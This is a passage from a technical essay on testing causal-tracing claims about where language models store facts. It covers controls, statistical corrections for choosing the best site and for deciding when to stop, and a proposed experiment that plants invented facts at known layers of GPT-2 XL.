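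The choice of expert 69 doesn't seem to depend on any one group of relations, however. When Lu and colleagues left out a fifth of the relations at a time and chose the expert again, they got expert 69 all five times, and its advantage on the relations left out was 0.388. A larger sample with looser entry rules gave a similar advantage for Qwen3, 0.360. For Mixtral the advantage was −0.124, with an interval from −0.270 to 0.014, so it's safer to say that the chosen expert has no demonstrated advantage than that it is worse.

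Expert 69 accounts for only about half of the layer's average recovery, and it ranked first among the active experts for only 53 of 115 facts. The patches tested whether restoring it is sufficient for some recovery, but not whether removing it from a clean run would lose the answer. They also kept the router's choices fixed, whereas a model that lost an expert might use another. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to explain why one has a specific expert and the other doesn't. Lu and colleagues say that their effects do not identify where knowledge is stored.

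### A protocol

A causal tracing protocol can combine these controls with checks on the procedure itself. Each row of the table lists a control, the alternative explanation it would rule out if the site passed, and the result that would count as evidence against the fact being stored there.

| Control | Rival reading | Result against storage at the site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupt with noise, with another subject and with a constant | The noise produced the peak | The site stands out only under noise |
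| Report logit difference as well as probability | The probability scale exaggerated a small lead | The lead disappears in logit difference |
| Restore one, three, five and ten layers | Overwriting neighbouring layers produced the peak | The peak needs wide windows, or moves with their width (this counts against a single layer more than against the block) |
| Choose the site on some wordings and test it on others | A cue in the prompt produced the peak | On new wordings the site does no better than others |
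| Patch in an average activation, and one from another fact | Removing a harmful activation was enough | Either substitute recovers about as much |
| Remove the site's contribution from a clean run | The site can supply the answer but normally doesn't | The answer survives, with backups disabled too |
| Damage the weights' response to the subject, then test other subjects | The site relays facts of all kinds | Facts about unrelated subjects disappear as well |
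| Look for the answer in the module's input and output | The property came from an earlier layer, or the module only identifies the subject | The answer is already in the input, or isn't yet in the output |
| Give every site the same budget | Any site would have worked | Random sites of the same size do as well |

The first four rows test whether the measurement is stable. They are necessary because the early site in GPT-2 XL was much weaker under token replacement than under noise. But a site that passes all four could still be relaying information rather than storing it, since a relay's effect can be just as stable. The rows on removal, other subjects and the module's input and output do more to distinguish storage from other explanations, but tracing studies leave them out most often.

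Damaging the weights' response to one subject won't show whether a module stores facts about that subject or only recognises it. A model that can no longer recognise the Space Needle loses facts about it and few others, just as it would if the facts themselves had been erased. Using a probe to read the answer from the module's output helps distinguish the two, but a probe can pick up information that later layers don't use.

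A better test is to insert the output into a version of the model that never learned the fact. That version should be able to answer if the output contains "Seattle" in usable form, but not if the output encodes only which landmark the prompt is about, because it would have no stored fact to retrieve. Such a version rarely exists for real landmarks, which is another reason to work with planted facts.

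Researchers should state what value replaces the removed output in the removal test, because using zero, the output's average or its value in the corrupted run can give different results. They should also test removing groups of components. Chang and colleagues included a method that ranks neurons by switching them off one at a time, and it wasn't the best at choosing a set to switch off together. If the answer survives the removal of one site, the fact may have a second copy. This is evidence against the site being the only store, but it could still be one of several.

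An equal budget means the same number of layers or parameters, and the same effort, at each site. For edits, this includes tuning the method separately at every site, because a default setting developed for layer 18, for example, will favour that layer. Separate tuning also matters because trained edits to randomly chosen attention heads often worked as well as edits to the heads that a probe had selected.

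### Choosing the best site and deciding when to stop

Researchers often make results look firmer than they are by scanning many sites and reporting the best, or by adding prompts until the result looks clear. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) takes statistical methods designed for these two problems and adapts them to interpretability experiments.

The experimenter first has to say what the reported number is an average of, by naming the population of prompts and the interventions applied to them. The score for each prompt is the fraction of the lost behaviour that the patch recovers, with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. Suppose the experimenter fixes the number of prompts, n, in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured average then lies within

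√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true one. For 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.043.

If the experimenter scans the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL and reports the best, each layer's interval has to be wider so that all 48 hold at once. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of sites and widens the margin to 0.061. A lead of 0.05 over the next layer would then be weak evidence of a real difference unless the two layers were compared directly. Scanning every token position as well would widen the margin further, though it grows slowly with the number of sites.

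Researchers who check the results after every prompt need a different correction, because a run of lucky prompts will eventually make the results look good enough to stop. Asiaee uses intervals that hold at all sample sizes n at once. The simplest version replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²). These values add up to δ over all n, so the total risk of error is at most δ. For a single site and 1,000 prompts, the margin becomes 0.095.

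That is a lot, in large part because the first version assumes nothing about how much the scores vary. A second version uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value of the true average, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next score will fall above or below that value. If the candidate is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the method discards any candidate for which the gambler does reach 20. When the scores vary little, it discards wrong candidates quickly.

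Asiaee tried both versions on attention-head circuits in GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. After 2,000 runs, the margin was about 0.070 with the simple version and 0.005 with the betting version. The betting version needed 102 runs to establish that a circuit of 13 heads recovers at least 90% of the behaviour, and 357 runs for 95%.

Circuits with 3 to 13 heads all recovered 96% to 97%, and the three-head circuit passed the 90% mark after 110 runs. A precise estimate of high recovery is therefore compatible with several different circuits. Asiaee notes that the method estimates a chosen quantity and can't show whether that quantity captures the mechanism.

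For localisation, the difference between two sites on the same prompts is usually more relevant, and the same intervals apply to it. Pairing removes variation that the sites share. It also guards against the upward bias from the cut-off at 0. If restoring an irrelevant site raises the score by 0.1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.1 on the others, the true average is 0, but the average after setting negative values to 0 is 0.05. A random site with the same amount of variation would show the same false effect, so the difference would be about 0.

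The result also holds only for the stated intervention. In a test on a small image classifier, Asiaee compared the network with a simplified version that kept half of one layer's 512 units. The two agreed in 99.0% of tests when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being replaced with its value on another image, and in 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Likewise, certifying a tracing result under one kind of noise does not show that it holds under token replacement.

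The intervals also assume independent prompts, which facts from CounterFact are not. As an illustration, take 1,000 facts, with 40 in each of 25 relations, and suppose that scores within a relation have a correlation of 0.1. The sample then carries about as much information as

1,000 / (1 + 39 × 0.1) ≈ 204

independent facts, and an honest interval is 2.2 times as wide as the naive one. Resampling whole relations, as Lu and colleagues did, takes care of this. The rival reading is that one or two relations produce the whole average. If the site's advantage vanishes when every relation has equal weight, the result counts against a general claim about where the model stores facts, though it could still hold for, say, places.

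A site can score highest by luck, so the experimenter should choose it on one set of facts and test it on another. If its advantage over other sites disappears on the second set, the original map was no reason to prefer it. All facts that share a relation should go in the same set, and the experimenter should fix the measure, window and threshold before looking at the test facts.

### A proposal: move the fact and trace it again

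One possible control is to insert the same facts at different depths in copies of one model and check whether the tracing map changes to match. If the bright areas on the map show where facts are stored, they should move with the facts. If they show where the model recognises a name, the map should stay much the same.

1. Invent 1,200 people, 30 for each of 40 relations such as birthplace and employer. Give each person one fact with a single-token answer, written in eight wordings. Within a relation, all names have the same number of tokens.
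2. Train copies of GPT-2 XL on six of the wordings, mixed with ordinary text. In each copy, only the MLP output matrices in one band of five layers can change. The bands are layers 4 to 8, 15 to 19 and 26 to 30, and the middle one covers the centre of the original MLP peak. Train five copies per band with different random seeds.
3. Keep the facts that all fifteen copies answer correctly in the two unused wordings. If fewer than 600 remain, improve the training and start again. Then put a band's original weights back and confirm that the copy loses the new facts. It has to, because nothing else has changed.
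4. Use 20 of the relations to debug the code. Trace the facts from the other 20 only once, in the unused wordings, with the copies labelled so that the analyst can't tell which band holds the facts.
5. Corrupt each prompt by swapping in another invented person from the same relation who has a different answer. Restore the MLP outputs in windows that match the three bands, at one token position at a time. For each window, record the fraction of the logit difference recovered at the best position. Repeat with noise and with probability, but leave those results out of the decision.

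Two numbers then decide the outcome. The hit rate is how often the window with the largest effect is the band that holds the fact. Guessing would give one third. The shift measures whether the map responds at all when the fact moves. Write T_A(B) for the effect of restoring band B in a copy that holds the fact in band A. For each pair of bands,

shift = ½ [ T_A(A) − T_A(B) + T_B(B) − T_B(A) ]

If band A recovers 0.4 and band B recovers 0.1 in both copies, the shift is ½ (0.3 − 0.3) = 0. If each band recovers 0.4 when it holds the fact and 0.1 when it doesn't, the shift is 0.3. The analyst averages the shift over the three pairs of bands. Training might also make a band more influential for every prompt, so the analyst computes the same shift for real facts that GPT-2 XL already knew and subtracts that shift from the average.

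Each of the two numbers gets a 97.5% confidence interval, which keeps the overall risk of error at 5%. The analyst computes the intervals by resampling whole relations and training seeds. The rules apply in order.

| Result | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| The hit rate's interval lies entirely above two thirds | For facts planted this way, the brightest MLP window marks the store |
| Otherwise, the shift's interval lies entirely above 0.10 | The map responds to where the fact is, but the brightest window may be somewhere else |
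| Otherwise, the hit rate's interval lies below two thirds and the shift's lies below 0.10 | Tracing fails to locate a fact whose place is known |
| Anything else | Undecided, so repeat with more relations |

The first threshold is two thirds because a method that could recognise only two of the three bands would never exceed it. The threshold of 0.10 is a judgement. In the original map of GPT-2 XL, the best MLP window at the last subject token recovered about 0.27 more of the total effect than the best attention window, and a shift much smaller than that difference would be hard to use.

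The test is easy for tracing to pass, because it offers only three candidate bands and one of them is always right. Passing would therefore not show that GPT-2 XL stores its own facts in the middle layers, since pretraining may have stored them quite differently. Failure would be more informative, especially if the same window showed the strongest effect in all fifteen copies. The early site would then look much more like a place where the model identifies the prompt's subject.
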